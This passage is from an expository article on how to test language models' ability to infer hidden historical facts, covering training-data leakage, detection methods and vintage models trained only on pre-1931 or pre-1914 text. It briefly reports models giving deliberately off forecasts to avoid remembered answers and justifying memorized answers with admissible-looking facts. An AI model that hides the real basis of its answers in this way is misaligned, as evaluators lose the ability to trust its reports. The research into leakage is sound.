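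Real cases are less absolute, because a file sometimes shows that ministers considered an agreement and refused. As an invented example, suppose that 100 out of 1,000 such suspicions are true, and that an archive eventually releases a decisive document for half of the true ones and 2% of the false ones. The test then contains 50 questions whose answer is yes and 18 whose answer is no. A question in the test therefore has a 74% probability of yes, compared with 10% for all the suspicions.

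Paleka and colleagues found a milder form of this in two forecasting collections, where the answers to at least 3.8% and 10% of the questions could be inferred from the fact that they had been settled early. They propose using a question only if the tester could have confirmed the answer by the day of scoring, whatever it turned out to be. The question about Anthropic's third quarter meets this rule because the same filing would have shown either a profit or a loss. So does a question about how a cabinet voted, if the archive releases the minutes whichever way the vote went. Questions about whether something secret existed usually don't, so the rule excludes many of the most interesting questions. It also doesn't make released secrets any more like those that stay hidden.

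### Telling the model to ignore what it knows

The easiest defense is to instruct the model to use nothing from after the chosen date. Liu and colleagues used ExAnte to test such instructions on three models from 2024. For questions with a single answer, they first checked that the model could state the later fact, since otherwise it would have nothing to leak. Then they told it to imagine an earlier date and asked again. The table shows how often later knowledge got into the answers, first when the prompt only set the date and then when it also forbade using later information.

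| Task | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A share price one year ahead | 87%, then 7% | 87%, then 44% | 36%, then 6% |
| The date of a surprise event one week ahead | 67%, then 38% | 60%, then 27% | 97%, then 98% |
| The date of a surprise event one year ahead | 12%, then 4% | 28%, then 2% | 86%, then 72% |
| Notable research papers published before the date | 82%, then 86% | 66%, then 81% | 78%, then 77% |

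The instruction worked well in some cases and not at all in others. Asking the models to review their own answers often worked better. It cut Gemini's figure for events a week ahead from 97% to 20%, but made little difference to GPT-4o's lists of research papers.

The share prices also show that a low leakage rate can be misleading. Liu and colleagues counted a price as leaked if it came within 3% of the real one. GPT-4o's rate fell from 87% to 7%, but the average gap between its predictions and those of human analysts grew from $72 to $491. The model avoided the remembered price without producing a sensible forecast. Testers want the answer the model would have given if it didn't know the outcome, but an instruction to forget may produce a deliberately wrong one.

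### Checking whether a model remembers

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, measure memory directly. They give the model a company's name, its ticker symbol and a date, and ask whether the share price rose or fell that day. The model may answer only "up," "down" or "unknown." A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word before producing one, so the researchers can read off the probabilities of the three answers. They call the sum of the first two the Lookahead Propensity, or LAP:

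LAP = P(up) + P(down).

The prompt contains no news, so a value near 1 means that the model remembers the day, or answers as if it does, while a value near 0 means that it declines to answer. Kodak's shares rose by as much as 318% on July 29, 2020, after the company announced a government loan to make drug ingredients. Given only the name, ticker and date, Llama-3.3-70B assigned a probability of 0.9999 to "up."

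Remembering a day doesn't prove that the model used the memory when it made its forecast, so there is a second step. Gao and colleagues separately ask the model to judge the news headline, as a normal forecasting study would, and then fit the equation

return = a + b × forecast + c × LAP + d × (forecast × LAP).

If d is positive, the forecasts predict returns better on days the model remembers better, which is a sign of contamination. For dates within the training data, a one-step improvement in the model's judgment of a headline was associated with a next-day return 0.21 percentage points higher. When LAP was one standard deviation above average, that figure was 0.067 points larger, or about a third. In 2024, after the model's training data ended, LAP dropped almost to zero and the extra effect disappeared.

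A tester could adapt the method to secrets by leaving out the packet and offering the answers "yes," "no" and "unknown," but the result would be harder to interpret. Only memory can give a model good grounds to say how Kodak's shares moved on one particular Wednesday, but general knowledge of a government may give it good grounds to suspect a secret agreement. A confident answer about a secret without the packet could therefore come from memory or general knowledge. Comparing the model with an earlier one from the same family, released before the record was, would help distinguish the two. The tester also needs access to the model's word probabilities, which companies don't always provide.

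Another check examines the reasons the model gives. In *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026) split a model's explanation into individual claims and look up when each first became public. They weight each claim by how much it changed the prediction, using the Shapley value, a formula from game theory that averages what a claim adds over every order in which the claims could be added.

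Take an invented explanation with two claims. Claim A is that a ministry declined to comment, and claim B is that a court fined it the following year. Suppose that A alone improves the prediction by 0.2, B alone by 0.4 and the two together by 0.5. A adds 0.2 if it comes first and 0.1 if it comes second, so its weight is 0.15. B adds 0.4 or 0.3, so its weight is 0.35. Only B dates from after the packet closed, which makes the leaked share of the reasoning

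0.35/(0.15 + 0.35) = 70%.

Simply counting the claims would have given 50%. A longer explanation has too many combinations to try, so Zhang and colleagues run the model on a sample.

They applied the check to 2,769 forecasting questions and three models (Qwen3.5-35B, Kimi-K2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4). The table gives the lowest and highest leaked share among the three models.

| What the model had | Events before every model's cutoff | Events after every model's cutoff |
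| --- | --- | --- |
| An instruction about the date | 1.0–5.2% | 0.2–0.6% |
| The instruction and a review of its own answer | 0.8–1.7% | 0.2–0.5% |
| Web search with a date filter | 4.7–13.1% | 16.7–18.5% |
| Filtered search and a check of every claim | 0.8–1.8% | 2.7–4.2% |

The right-hand column shows leakage from search alone, because no model could have learned those outcomes in training. Even with a date filter on, about a sixth of the reasoning that mattered came from pages the filter should have excluded. In the last row, a program discarded the leaked claims, searched again and wrote the final answer using only the claims that had passed. For events before the cutoff, this worsened the models' Brier scores by at most 0.015 compared with unchecked search.

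The check covers only what a model writes. A model that has memorized the answer can still support it with old, admissible facts, much as the models in Al Ameen's study attached real quotations to answers the quotations didn't establish. The models may therefore have memorized more than the low figures in the first row suggest.

*Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) presents a test of how well models can write like people from 1831 to 1930. The test uses period texts that the models might have seen, so the researchers checked whether the models remembered them. They took 60 passages of about 100 words from 16 of the books. Each passage contained a name that was fictional or too obscure to guess. They removed the names and asked four models to fill in the blanks. The models got none right in 240 tries.

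This is a good result for their purpose, and it helped that they avoided famous books, which models are most likely to have memorized. A tester could run the same check on the names in a released file. A correct answer would be strong evidence that the model had been trained on the material, since nobody could guess the name, but repeated failures would be only weak evidence that it had not. The training data may include a newspaper's summary reporting that a minister approved a secret payment, even if the model can't reproduce a line of the minutes. Underwood and colleagues also think it is too late to build a historical test whose texts no model could have been trained on. They prefer to let researchers leave chosen books out of training, which people who build vintage models can do but those who test a company's finished product cannot.

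### Correcting the score

When some leakage is unavoidable, a tester may try to estimate its effect and subtract it. Many researchers compare a model's scores on events before and after its cutoff and attribute any drop to the absence of memorized outcomes. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* shows that this comparison can indicate leakage where there is none. Five leading models answered questions about events at least 30 days after their cutoffs, so none could have memorized an outcome. Four of the five still did significantly better on the earlier half of the questions, by as much as 0.061 in Brier score relative to human forecasters. A model's training data is legitimately more useful for predicting events in the months just after its cutoff than later ones, and the resulting decline in scores looks just like leakage.

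The paper proves that the scores alone can't separate the two, however many questions the tester adds. The tester can separate them by comparing the scores with those of a second model known to be clean. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model under test has a Brier score of 0.15 on events before its cutoff and 0.20 on later ones, a gap of 0.05. A comparable model that can't have seen any of the outcomes scores 0.19 and 0.21 on the same questions. Its gap of 0.02 comes from causes other than leakage, such as harder questions or staler knowledge. The remaining 0.03 is the estimated benefit from leakage, so the adjusted score on the earlier events is 0.15 + 0.03 = 0.18.

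The correction depends on a well-matched clean model. Comparing Qwen3.5-35B with the much older GPT-3.5-Turbo produced an apparent leak of 0.055, but the apparent leak was not significant when Qwen was compared with GPT-5, a better match.

The researchers tested their methods by planting a leak. They trained two copies of one model on the same documents, but added the outcomes of 988 forecasting questions to one copy's documents. One document stating a question's outcome improved the Brier score by about 0.01, and 64 improved it by 0.063. With 64 documents, the gain was 13 times as large on the hardest fifth of the questions as on the easiest fifth. The methods detected the leak at the right date and found none in the clean copy, but they overestimated its size. The estimated jump at the cutoff was 0.052, about twice the true average gain of 0.024, partly because the planted documents had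 also made the model worse at later questions.

The researchers found one clear sign of leakage among the commercial models. GPT-5.5 gained 0.078 on events just before its December 2025 cutoff, compared with forecasts related models had made in real time. They found nothing significant in five other models whose raw scores had looked suspicious, though they could have missed leaks smaller than about 0.05 to 0.1.

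These methods need hundreds of questions on each side of a date. For concealed facts, the tester would have to sort the questions by when the records came out instead of when the events happened, and nobody seems to have assembled enough released secrets to do this. The correction also applies to an average, so it can't show whether the model had memorized any particular secret.

### Recording the answers first

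The strongest design is to collect the model's answers before the record comes out and publish a dated hash of each one. This keeps the record out of the training data, and a tester who doesn't know the answer can't reveal it through the wording or the choice of documents. The real-time forecasts that exposed GPT-5.5's advantage are useful for the same reason, since ForecastBench, a public forecasting benchmark, had stored them before the events took place.

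Even when answers are recorded early, a model can reason that the tester will only score a "yes", so the rule about confirming every possible answer still applies. Earlier leaks and rumors also remain a problem, so someone has to look for them.

The main drawback is the wait between asking the question and the release of the records, which can be short even when the secret is old. In the Anthropic example, the packet closed four days before the filing. If an archive announces in the autumn that it will open a set of 25-year-old files in January, a tester can collect answers in December and score them within weeks. Court exhibits are less convenient, because nobody knows when a judge will unseal them or whether the parties will settle first.

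A tester who wants results sooner can instead keep a copy of an open-weight model, which anyone can download, and question it the day the record is released. The model's weights can't contain the record if its developer published them before the record came out. But the tester then knows the answers while writing the questions, and companies such as Anthropic don't offer their models for download.

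Waiting also limits how many questions a tester can score. Suppose a model beats the base rate by 0.04 on average, about as much as the best model in the study by Turtel and colleagues, and its advantage varies from question to question with a standard deviation of 0.2. The tester then needs about 100 independent questions before the average advantage is twice its standard error. One season of company results could supply them, but a hundred cabinet decisions or sealed exhibits could take years to be released, and by then the developer will probably have replaced the model that gave the answers.

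## Language models trained only on old text

A tester could avoid the wait, and most of the risk of leakage, by using a model that has never read anything written after a chosen date. The term "vintage language model" for such a system comes from *Vintage Large Language Models*, the transcript of a talk by Owain Evans. He considers cutoffs from Roman times to 2021. For example, he suggests giving a model trained up to 2019 the early evidence about the Covid pandemic and asking it what would happen next. A tester could likewise give a model an evidence packet about an old secret and ask it what was concealed.

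Developers train these models from scratch because they can't reliably remove knowledge of later events from an existing model. In *History LLMs*, Göttlich, Loibner and Voth argue that no prompt can fully remove a modern model's hindsight, and they compare the model to a historian of the 1938 Munich Agreement who can't forget the war that followed. Period style is also difficult to imitate. In *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025) found that a current model didn't match the style of a period even when given examples of its prose. Further training on old text produced writing that fooled an automated judge but not human readers.

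Evans doesn't think leakage can be zero, because what people keep from the past depends on what they care about later. A minor official's letters may survive in a digital collection only because he turned out to have known a secret. But Evans thinks leakage can be very low, and several teams have tried to achieve this.

### Talkie, a model from 1930

The largest vintage model published so far is talkie, which Levine, Duvenaud and Radford released in April 2026 (*Introducing talkie*). It has 13 billion parameters, the numbers that are adjusted during training. It was trained on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, patents and court rulings. Levine and colleagues chose that cutoff because works from before 1931 are out of copyright in the United States.

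To see how the model responds to events after its cutoff, they measured how much descriptions of those events surprised it. A language model gives every text a probability, and the less probable the text, the greater the surprise:

surprise in bits per byte = −log₂ P(text)/(length of the text in bytes).

A byte is roughly one letter, so a 100-letter description that scores 1.2 bits per byte has a probability of 2⁻¹²⁰, and one that scores 1.6 has a probability of 2⁻¹⁶⁰, about a trillion times smaller. Levine and colleagues scored nearly 5,000 event descriptions from the *New York Times* feature "On This Day." Scores rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then leveled off. One would expect this of a model that hasn't read about the events, but part of the rise may come from unfamiliar language in the later descriptions, such as "television network."

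Some later information still got into the model. When asked who was president in 1936, talkie named Franklin Roosevelt and listed laws from his New Deal. Levine and colleagues report that it also contains some information about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Later text can get in through misdated documents or through old books with modern introductions and footnotes. The team had filtered the collection with a program that looks for anachronistic phrases, but the program missed some later text. The 1930 model could also sometimes answer questions from the 1950s, according to 张 (2026) in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*, a report for China's *Science and Technology Daily*.

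Levine and colleagues hoped to release a model on the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, in the summer of 2026. Their page still listed it as a plan in September, and no larger vintage model seems to have appeared since.

### A model from 1913 and a test for leaks

*A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) introduces a smaller model and a more direct test for leakage. The model, TypewriterLM, has 7.24 billion parameters and was trained on 54 billion tokens of English written between 1700 and 1913. Almost 98% of the tokens came from books in Harvard's library.

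The test used 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025 from Wikipedia's timelines. The average surprise of each vintage model rose around its cutoff, while that of a modern Llama model stayed fairly flat. Because averages can obscure individual leaks, the researchers also described events to the models and asked what each event was and when it happened. They excluded descriptions that contained a year and events that a modern Gemini model couldn't identify and date, which left 1,744 questions. Gemini graded the answers. The strict grade required the right year and some correct detail that wasn't in the question, while the relaxed grade required only the detail.

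The table gives the percentage of answers that passed each grade. "Later events" are those after the model's cutoff, so a pass there suggests a leak.

| Model | Cutoff | Earlier events, strict / relaxed | Later events, strict / relaxed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Talkie, chat version | 1930 | 34.5 / 53.3 | 0.0 / 0.9 |
| TypewriterLM, larger chat training set | 1913 | 6.2 / 20.3 | 0.1 / 0.6 |
| GPT-1900, chat version | 1900 | 5.6 / 13.5 | 0.0 / 0.2 |
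| Mr. Chatterbox | 1899 | 0.2 / 1.2 | 0.0 / 0.1 |
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1875 | 0.0 / 0.5 | 0.0 / 0.0 |

Leakage appears small, at one event out of 1,168 (0.1%) for TypewriterLM and about nine out of 1,025 (0.9%) for talkie. However, these tests can't detect leakage in a model that can't recall its training data. TimeCapsuleLLM leaked nothing, but it also recalled almost nothing from before its cutoff.

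A rough correction is to divide the leakage rate by the recall rate. If talkie recalls later events as readily as earlier ones when its training data covers them, then that data covers 0.9/53.3, or roughly 2%, of the later events. For TypewriterLM the figure is 3%. The true shares could well be higher, because an event described in a single stray document is harder to recall than one described in hundreds of books. They would be lower if some of the answers accepted under the relaxed grade were lucky guesses.

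Luo and colleagues traced two leaks to their sources. TypewriterLM gave 1918 as the year of Czechoslovakia's founding, probably because its training data included a volume of *Mineral Resources of the United States*, a series that began in 1882. An earlier version described the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which appears in the journal of the House of Representatives, a series that began in 1789. For some series, the library's catalog gave only the first volume's publication year, so the filter let every later volume through.

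### Getting an answer out of a vintage model

A newly trained language model only continues text. To make it answer questions, developers train it further on examples of questions and answers, which usually come from modern people or AI. Levine and colleagues began with material from old etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias. They then had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge talkie's answers, which raised talkie's average rating for following instructions from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5, and finished with training on conversations between talkie and Claude Opus 4.6. After this process, a smaller version of talkie wrote in lists, like a modern website.

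The later training may also have taught talkie facts. Before this training, talkie passed the relaxed grade on 8.8% of earlier events and 0.3% of later ones. Afterwards, it passed on 53.3% and 0.9%. Correct answers about earlier events increased sixfold and leaked answers threefold, which suggests that the training mainly taught talkie to answer questions. But there were too few leaked answers to rule out some contamination.

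Developers have tried two ways to keep modern influence out of this stage. *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026) used a small modern model to label each training example as timeless or time-sensitive and kept only the timeless ones. That may be enough for a model whose cutoff is a few years ago, but Luo and colleagues argue that a model with a 1913 cutoff would still pick up modern habits of language. They required every answer in TypewriterLM's chat training to come from a passage in an old document and to use only words from that passage, plus a short list of words such as "the" and "this." Modern AI still helped write some of the questions and select the examples.

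A tester could skip this stage and read the answer from the untuned model's probabilities. In an invented example, "The two governments have secretly agreed to divide Poland" has 46 bits of surprise, and the same sentence with "have not secretly agreed" has 41. After the tester gives the model the packet, the figures are 43 and 41. The odds of the first sentence against the second have risen from 2⁻⁵ (1 to 32) to 2⁻² (1 to 4), so the packet has multiplied them by eight. Wording alone may make either sentence more surprising, but that effect should be similar before and after the packet and largely cancel. If secret agreements accompany 10% of comparable treaties, the starting odds of an agreement are 1 to 9. Multiplying by eight gives odds of 8 to 9, a probability of 0.47, which the tester can score in the usual way.

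### Two secrets from the Second World War

Two well-documented secrets show how a tester might choose the cutoff and the packet: the German-Soviet protocol of August 1939, and Britain's success in reading messages the German forces enciphered on the Enigma machine. Both tests are only designs, and nobody appears to have tested a vintage model on either secret or on any other concealed fact.

| | Secret protocol | Enigma |
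| --- | --- | --- |
| Question | By August 31, 1939, had Germany agreed to leave Finland to the Soviet Union? (Repeat for Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania.) | In 1943, was Britain regularly reading German military messages enciphered on Enigma? |
| Model's cutoff | Before August 1939 | 1946 or earlier |
| Packet closes | October 31, 1939 | December 31, 1946 |
| Answer first in print | 1946 | Between 1967 and 1974 |
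| Official record | German files, published in 1948 | Decrypted messages, opened from 1977 |

*Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), a paper on models trained on Polish text from before 1918, describes Ranke-4B, a family of 4-billion-parameter models built by Göttlich and colleagues. Their cutoffs, which range from 1913 to 1946, cover the right years. The 1946 cutoff suits Enigma but is too late for the protocol, which was in print by then. Talkie's official cutoff is early enough for both, but the model should contain nothing about Hitler's years in power, so the packet would have to supply them. Talkie has also picked up some information about the postwar division of Europe, which is itself a hint about the protocol.

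**The protocol packet** would start with the two governments' published treaty. Several earlier Soviet non-aggression treaties had let one side withdraw if the other attacked a third country, but this one had no such clause. The packet would then add newspaper reports of the German invasion of Poland on September 1, the Soviet invasion on September 17, and the line the two governments announced a few days later. German troops had already passed that line in places and pulled back. By the end of October, the Soviet Union had obtained military bases in all three Baltic countries. The packet should also include press speculation about a deal.

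The right answers are yes for Finland, Estonia and Latvia and no for Lithuania, which the August protocol assigned to Germany. The two governments moved it to the Soviet side in a second secret protocol on September 28. A model that inferred the August terms from the Soviet bases would get Lithuania wrong. There were public clues to the difference. Germany had seized the port of Memel from Lithuania in March, and in the autumn it began to move ethnic Germans out of Estonia and Latvia but not Lithuania. The tester could also run the questions with a packet that ends on August 31, when the treaty was almost the only evidence, to see how much the later evidence changed the answers.

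The German files contain the answer for each country, whether yes or no, so these questions avoid the bias of asking only about agreements that turned up. But the questions suggest that some deal existed, so a careful tester would mix them with similar questions about governments that made no such deal.

**The Enigma packet** would include patents and sales brochures from the 1920s, when companies could buy an early version of the machine, and Winston Churchill's history of the First World War, which revealed in 1923 that the British navy had used a captured German codebook. The strongest clue came late in 1945, when a congressional inquiry into Pearl Harbor disclosed that the United States had been reading Japan's diplomatic messages. Other evidence suggested that Enigma had not been broken. Germany kept using it until the end of the war, so its experts presumably thought it safe, and radar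 and long-range aircraft offered a good public explanation for the defeat of the German submarines.

For the Enigma item, any cutoff before 1967 would be safe in principle, because a Polish book published that year described the breaking of Enigma before the war. A French book followed in 1973, and the British memoir that reached a wide public came out in 1974. But the errors Luo and colleagues found in library dates could ruin either item. For example, the State Department's series of diplomatic papers began in 1861, but its volumes about 1939 came out in the 1950s. A filter that dated every volume to 1861 would give the model reports from American diplomats who had learned of the deal.

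### Weak models and uneven comparisons

Current vintage models would probably do badly on both items, and their failure would be little help in judging whether the evidence was sufficient. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions where guessing gets about 25% right, Luo and colleagues found that TypewriterLM scored 27.9% and talkie 35.6%. Qwen3-4B, a modern model less than a third of talkie's size, scored 51.6%. Talkie, whose training text contains nothing about computers, can learn a little programming from examples in its prompt, but its correct programs are one-liners or small changes to the examples. In one case, it turned a program that encodes a message into one that decodes it by replacing a plus sign with a minus.

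Michael Hla, an independent researcher, ran a test closer to inferring a secret. He trained a model called Machina Mirabilis on text from before 1900 and, according to 张, gave it experimental results that physicists later explained with quantum theory and relativity, to see whether it would find the explanations. It mostly failed, producing plausible sentences in the style of old physics books, though it once suggested that light breaks up into many separate pulses, which is close to the right idea. Discovering new physics is much harder than guessing at a treaty clause, but a model's tendency to imitate the period's prose would be a problem in both.

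Poor scans account for some of the weakness. Levine and colleagues found that, with the same amount of computing, a model trained on conventional machine transcriptions of old text achieved only 30% of the performance of one trained on human transcriptions. Simple cleaning raised this to 70%. Newer AI transcription is more accurate but sometimes inserts modern facts. A tester can avoid both problems for the short documents in an evidence packet by having a person type them out.

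Even a good score would be hard to compare with that of a current model. Levine and colleagues tried to make the comparison fair by training a "modern twin" of talkie on web text, with the same design and amount of computing. Talkie did worse on average, though about as well on basic language and arithmetic. Removing questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap in knowledge. The comparison is still imperfect because web pages and old books cover very different subjects as well as different periods, according to the notes that talkie-lm, the project's software account, publishes with the models.

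A test's wording also affects scores. Luo and colleagues had Claude rewrite 2,048 questions about everyday situations in the prose of around 1800. TypewriterLM's score rose from 36% to 40%, while Qwen3-4B's fell from 66% to 54%. A packet of original documents from 1939 would therefore lower a modern model's score somewhat, and a modern summary of them would lower a vintage model's.

These objections matter less when a tester compares two ways of reasoning in the same vintage model, as Finnveden proposed. The tester could ask the model for an immediate answer about the protocol, then ask again after it has listed the innocent explanations for each clue. Poor scans and old-fashioned prose affect both answers equally. However, a method that helps a weak model might not help a strong one, and the present models may be too weak to follow some methods.

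Recent cutoffs are more promising than historical ones because far more text survives from recent years, and it was digital from the start. *Wieszcz-XIX* describes ChronoGPT, a series with one model for each year from 1999 to 2024. The 1999 or 2000 version could be tested on Enron's original accounts, since its training text predates the company's collapse in 2001. But the largest model Luo and colleagues mention in such yearly families has only 4 billion parameters.

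Evans suggests a cheaper way to build a strong model trained only on old text. A developer could train a model on everything up to 2021, copy it, and continue training one copy on later text and the other on more passes through the old text. The two copies would have the same background up to 2021. A tester could give both the same packet about a secret whose record came out in 2023, and use the copy trained only on old text as the well-matched clean model needed to correct for leakage. Evans puts the cost of training a leading model at upwards of $200 million, so only a large AI company could build such a pair at full strength, although it would pay for training on the text up to 2021 only once.

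## Do released records represent what was hidden?

Even a tester who keeps every answer from the model can score it only on secrets whose records are eventually released. If officials release harmless secrets more readily than damaging ones, the score mostly measures how well the model does on harmless secrets.

Suppose, for example, that a government holds 1,000 secrets, 300 damaging and 700 harmless, and a model must classify each one. The government eventually releases 10% of the damaging secrets and 60% of the harmless ones, which makes 30 + 420 = 450 records. A model that always answers "harmless," without reading any evidence, would be right on 93% of the released records but only 70% of all 1,000 secrets.

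The test can also rank models in the wrong order. Suppose a second model recognizes 90% of the damaging secrets and 80% of the harmless ones.

| Model | Right on the 450 released secrets | Right on all 1,000 secrets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always answers "harmless" | 420 (93%) | 700 (70%) |
| Tells the two kinds apart fairly well | 363 (81%) | 830 (83%) |

Comparing the scores with the base rate would show that the first model's score means little, since "harmless" is the right answer for 93% of the released secrets. But it would also make the second model look worse than one that always answers "harmless". How closely real releases resemble this example depends on how the records become public.

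### Automatic release after 25 years

The main American declassification rule is Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009 and the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO) supervises. Agencies were still reviewing records under it in July 2026, when ISOO issued its *Updated Department of State Declassification Referral Waiver* (2026). Under the order, classified records of permanent historical value lose their classification on December 31 of the year they turn 25, whether or not anyone has reviewed them. If officials kept adding to a file, the 25 years run from its newest document, so a folder opened in 1990 and closed in 2005 is due at the end of 2030.

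Agencies can hold information back on nine grounds. These include exposing a spy, helping someone build weapons of mass destruction, weakening American codes and seriously harming relations with another country. Most of what they hold back should open at 50 years, but information that would identify a human source or reveal key weapon designs can wait until 75, or longer if an interagency appeals panel agrees. The National Archives' *Exemptions from Automatic Declassification* explains that an agency may also ask to delay a whole series of files if almost everything in it would qualify for an exemption. The few papers that don't qualify then stay closed too.

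These rules keep some subjects out of a test for decades. A tester using 25-year-old files could learn a lot about how well a model infers trade policy but almost nothing about how well it identifies informants. A record's rank also affects its chance of release. David (2007) found in *Two Steps Forward, One Step Back* that reviewers were declassifying a fairly large share of the records they read, but later reported in *Can We Finally See Those Records?* that relatively few high-level records had reached the public.

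The timing of a release can also depend on who asks and how persistently. In April 2011 the CIA released six First World War-era documents about invisible ink. Its director, Leon Panetta, said that recent advances in technology had made this possible. *CIA Declassifies Documents from World War I* (Aftergood, 2011) describes the requests that came before the release. The James Madison Project sued for the documents in 1998, but the CIA argued that its agents still used some of the methods, and a federal court accepted this in 2002. Two lawyers later asked for a declassification review, and in December 2010 they appealed to the interagency panel, which often overruled extreme claims of secrecy. The CIA released the documents before the panel acted.

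Aftergood couldn't say what technology, if any, had changed since 2002. The panel's record suggests a more ordinary explanation, that an appeal led to the release, although nobody has shown that it did. A tester who compiled a set of First World War secrets in 2010 would have found no released record for these, for reasons that had little to do with whether a model could work them out.

A president can also bypass the schedule. *Trump says Pulte can declassify ‘whatever’ he wants* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported in July 2026 that President Trump had offered Pulte, one of his officials, wide discretion over declassification, and described fears that this would expose intelligence secrets. An official with that discretion can choose to release files that help his side, and a test built from those releases would reflect that selection.

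### How the State Department reviews its cables

Agencies often lack the staff to meet the 25-year deadline, as Adam Klein notes in the article where he also warned about redactions. The State Department now uses machine learning to review its diplomatic cables, the messages between Washington and its embassies. Jeffery Charlston, who heads the department's review program, described the method in an article for the American Historical Association (2023). The developers trained a model to copy human reviewers' decisions on cables from 1995 and 1996, then checked it against the decisions on cables from 1997. The model gives each cable a score between 0 and 1.

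*Automating Declassification and FOIA Requests* (Stehle, Gersch and colleagues, 2024) reports that the model recommends declassifying cables that score below 0.10 and withholding those that score above 0.90, while people read everything in between. On its first pass through the 121,536 cables from 1998, the model recommended declassifying 72,891 and withholding 1,427, and left 47,218 undecided. After reviewers checked a sample and the developers retrained the model, only 8% remained undecided. The department eventually cleared 98% of the cables and withheld 2%. According to the State Department's *AI Pilot Results* (2024), the software had reviewed 450,000 cables by June 2024 and cut the number that people had to read by 80%.

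The 98% release rate accounts only for the State Department's own reasons for secrecy, so there may be more selection bias than it suggests. If a cable contains a CIA report, the CIA also has to decide whether to release it. The withheld 2% aren't a random sample either, and it is uncertain exactly which cables should be withheld. In a second check, reviewers agreed with 99.5% of the model's decisions to declassify but only 58.1% of its decisions to withhold. The developers had expected 85% agreement on decisions to withhold. Stehle and colleagues attribute the gap to reviewers misreading the guidance and say that clearer instructions fixed it.

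Because the model learns from earlier human decisions, it can repeat the reviewers' habits. If reviewers in 2020 were too cautious about one country, the model will tend to withhold cables about that country until someone notices. Charlston's team retrains it each year on a fresh sample of human decisions. This accounts for changes in what is sensitive but doesn't correct a habit the reviewers still have.

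### Requests and leaks

Under the Freedom of Information Act, agencies release records because somebody asked for them, and people ask about things they already suspect. US agencies received a record 1,707,197 requests in fiscal year 2025, according to the Department of Justice's *Summary of Fiscal Year 2025 Annual FOIA Reports Published*. But 25 large departments and agencies lost 16% of their full-time request staff in a year while their backlogs grew by 27%, according to *The Freedom of Information Act Ombudsman 2026 Report for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) from OGIS, the office that mediates disputes over requests. Adam Marshall, a lawyer who has fought such cases for journalists, writes in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA’s Frontier* that many reporters now use the law only for books. If so, fewer of the released records will concern recent events.

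The law also lets agencies withhold reasoning more readily than facts. One exemption covers records that were written before the agency decided (predecisional) and that give opinions, advice or recommendations (deliberative). Larooij and Graus used 4,502 sentences from Clinton White House papers that other researchers had labeled by hand, 29% of them as always deliberative. The exemption covered a suggestion that the president announce a new child-care corps, but not an estimate that up to 20,000 prisoners might be receiving benefits improperly. A tester could therefore learn the estimate but not what staff advised doing about it, which is often what strategic reasoning has to infer. Since 2016 agencies have not been able to use this exemption for records 25 or more years old, so it mainly affects questions about recent decisions.

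Sometimes an agency won't say whether any records exist, which is known as a Glomar response. A tester then can't tell how many records, if any, are missing from the released set. The Department of Justice's *2025 Chief FOIA Officer Report* counted 474 of these responses, but 26 of the department's 32 components either didn't track them or reported none.

Leaked records haven't been filtered by the reviewers, but they are limited to what the leaker could reach and wanted to publish. WikiLeaks obtained 251,000 State Department cables, most of them from 2005 to 2010. One estimate put these at 5% or 6% of the cables the department produced in those years, based on the assumption that they were a random sample. Souza, Coelho and colleagues (2016), in *Using Artificial Intelligence to Identify State Secrets*, doubt that assumption because the leaked cables mention the Wrangel Islands more often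 than Russia. The collection also includes nothing marked Top Secret.

A leaked diplomatic cable may not contain much of a secret. Gill and Spirling studied 160,000 leaked cables and distinguish substantive secrecy, which protects information that would damage the United States if published, from procedural secrecy, which protects the confidentiality of diplomatic conversation. A tester who assumed that every cable marked secret contained a concealed fact would include many routine talks.

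### What reviewers black out

When agencies release the same document twice, researchers can see what was hidden in the first version. Columbia University's History Lab compared such versions in a collection of over 117,000 documents, most of them from the Cold War, and found more than 5,000 passages that were visible in one version and blacked out in another. History Lab's *How The Declassification Engine Caught America's Most Redacted* lists the people whose names appeared unusually often in such passages from Dwight Eisenhower's presidency. The last column converts its logarithmic scores into ordinary ratios.

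| Person | Mentions in blacked-out text | All mentions | Frequency in blacked-out text relative to the whole collection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| İsmet İnönü, Turkish opposition leader | 5 | 32 | 55 times |
| Willy Brandt, mayor of West Berlin | 15 | 142 | 38 times |
| Mohammad Mossadegh, deposed Iranian prime minister | 7 | 115 | 22 times |
| Patrice Lumumba, first prime minister of Congo | 26 | 634 | 15 times |

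The counts are small, and one more mention of İnönü would change his ratio considerably. Still, the names suggest that reviewers were often protecting relations with foreign politicians. The restored passage about Brandt, for example, praises him as firmly on the American side and repeats a rude nickname about his parentage. A model that predicted a military secret behind every redaction would often be wrong.

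The comparison has the same weakness as the proposed test, because History Lab can recover only text that some agency has released. Passages that every agency still redacts are not counted, and they may be about quite different subjects.

Some redactions follow no clear rule. *Redaction nation* (Italie, 2019) gives examples from the National Security Archive, a private group that campaigns for open government. In 2003 the Defense Intelligence Agency released a 1975 profile of the Chilean dictator Augusto Pinochet and blacked out his fondness for scotch and pisco sours, although the government had published the whole profile in 1999. In 2014 reviewers hid remarks about the Cuban missile crisis that Khrushchev had made in a public speech. The archive's director, Tom Blanton, says a single objection is enough to get a passage blacked out. David Cole, then legal director of the American Civil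 Liberties Union, said officials have an incentive to withhold too much, because people see the mistake only when something is wrongly released.

Inconsistency of this kind is better for a tester than consistent censorship, because if reviewers blacked out passages at random, the remaining ones would be a fair sample. Souza and colleagues have the best figures on how much of the pattern is random.

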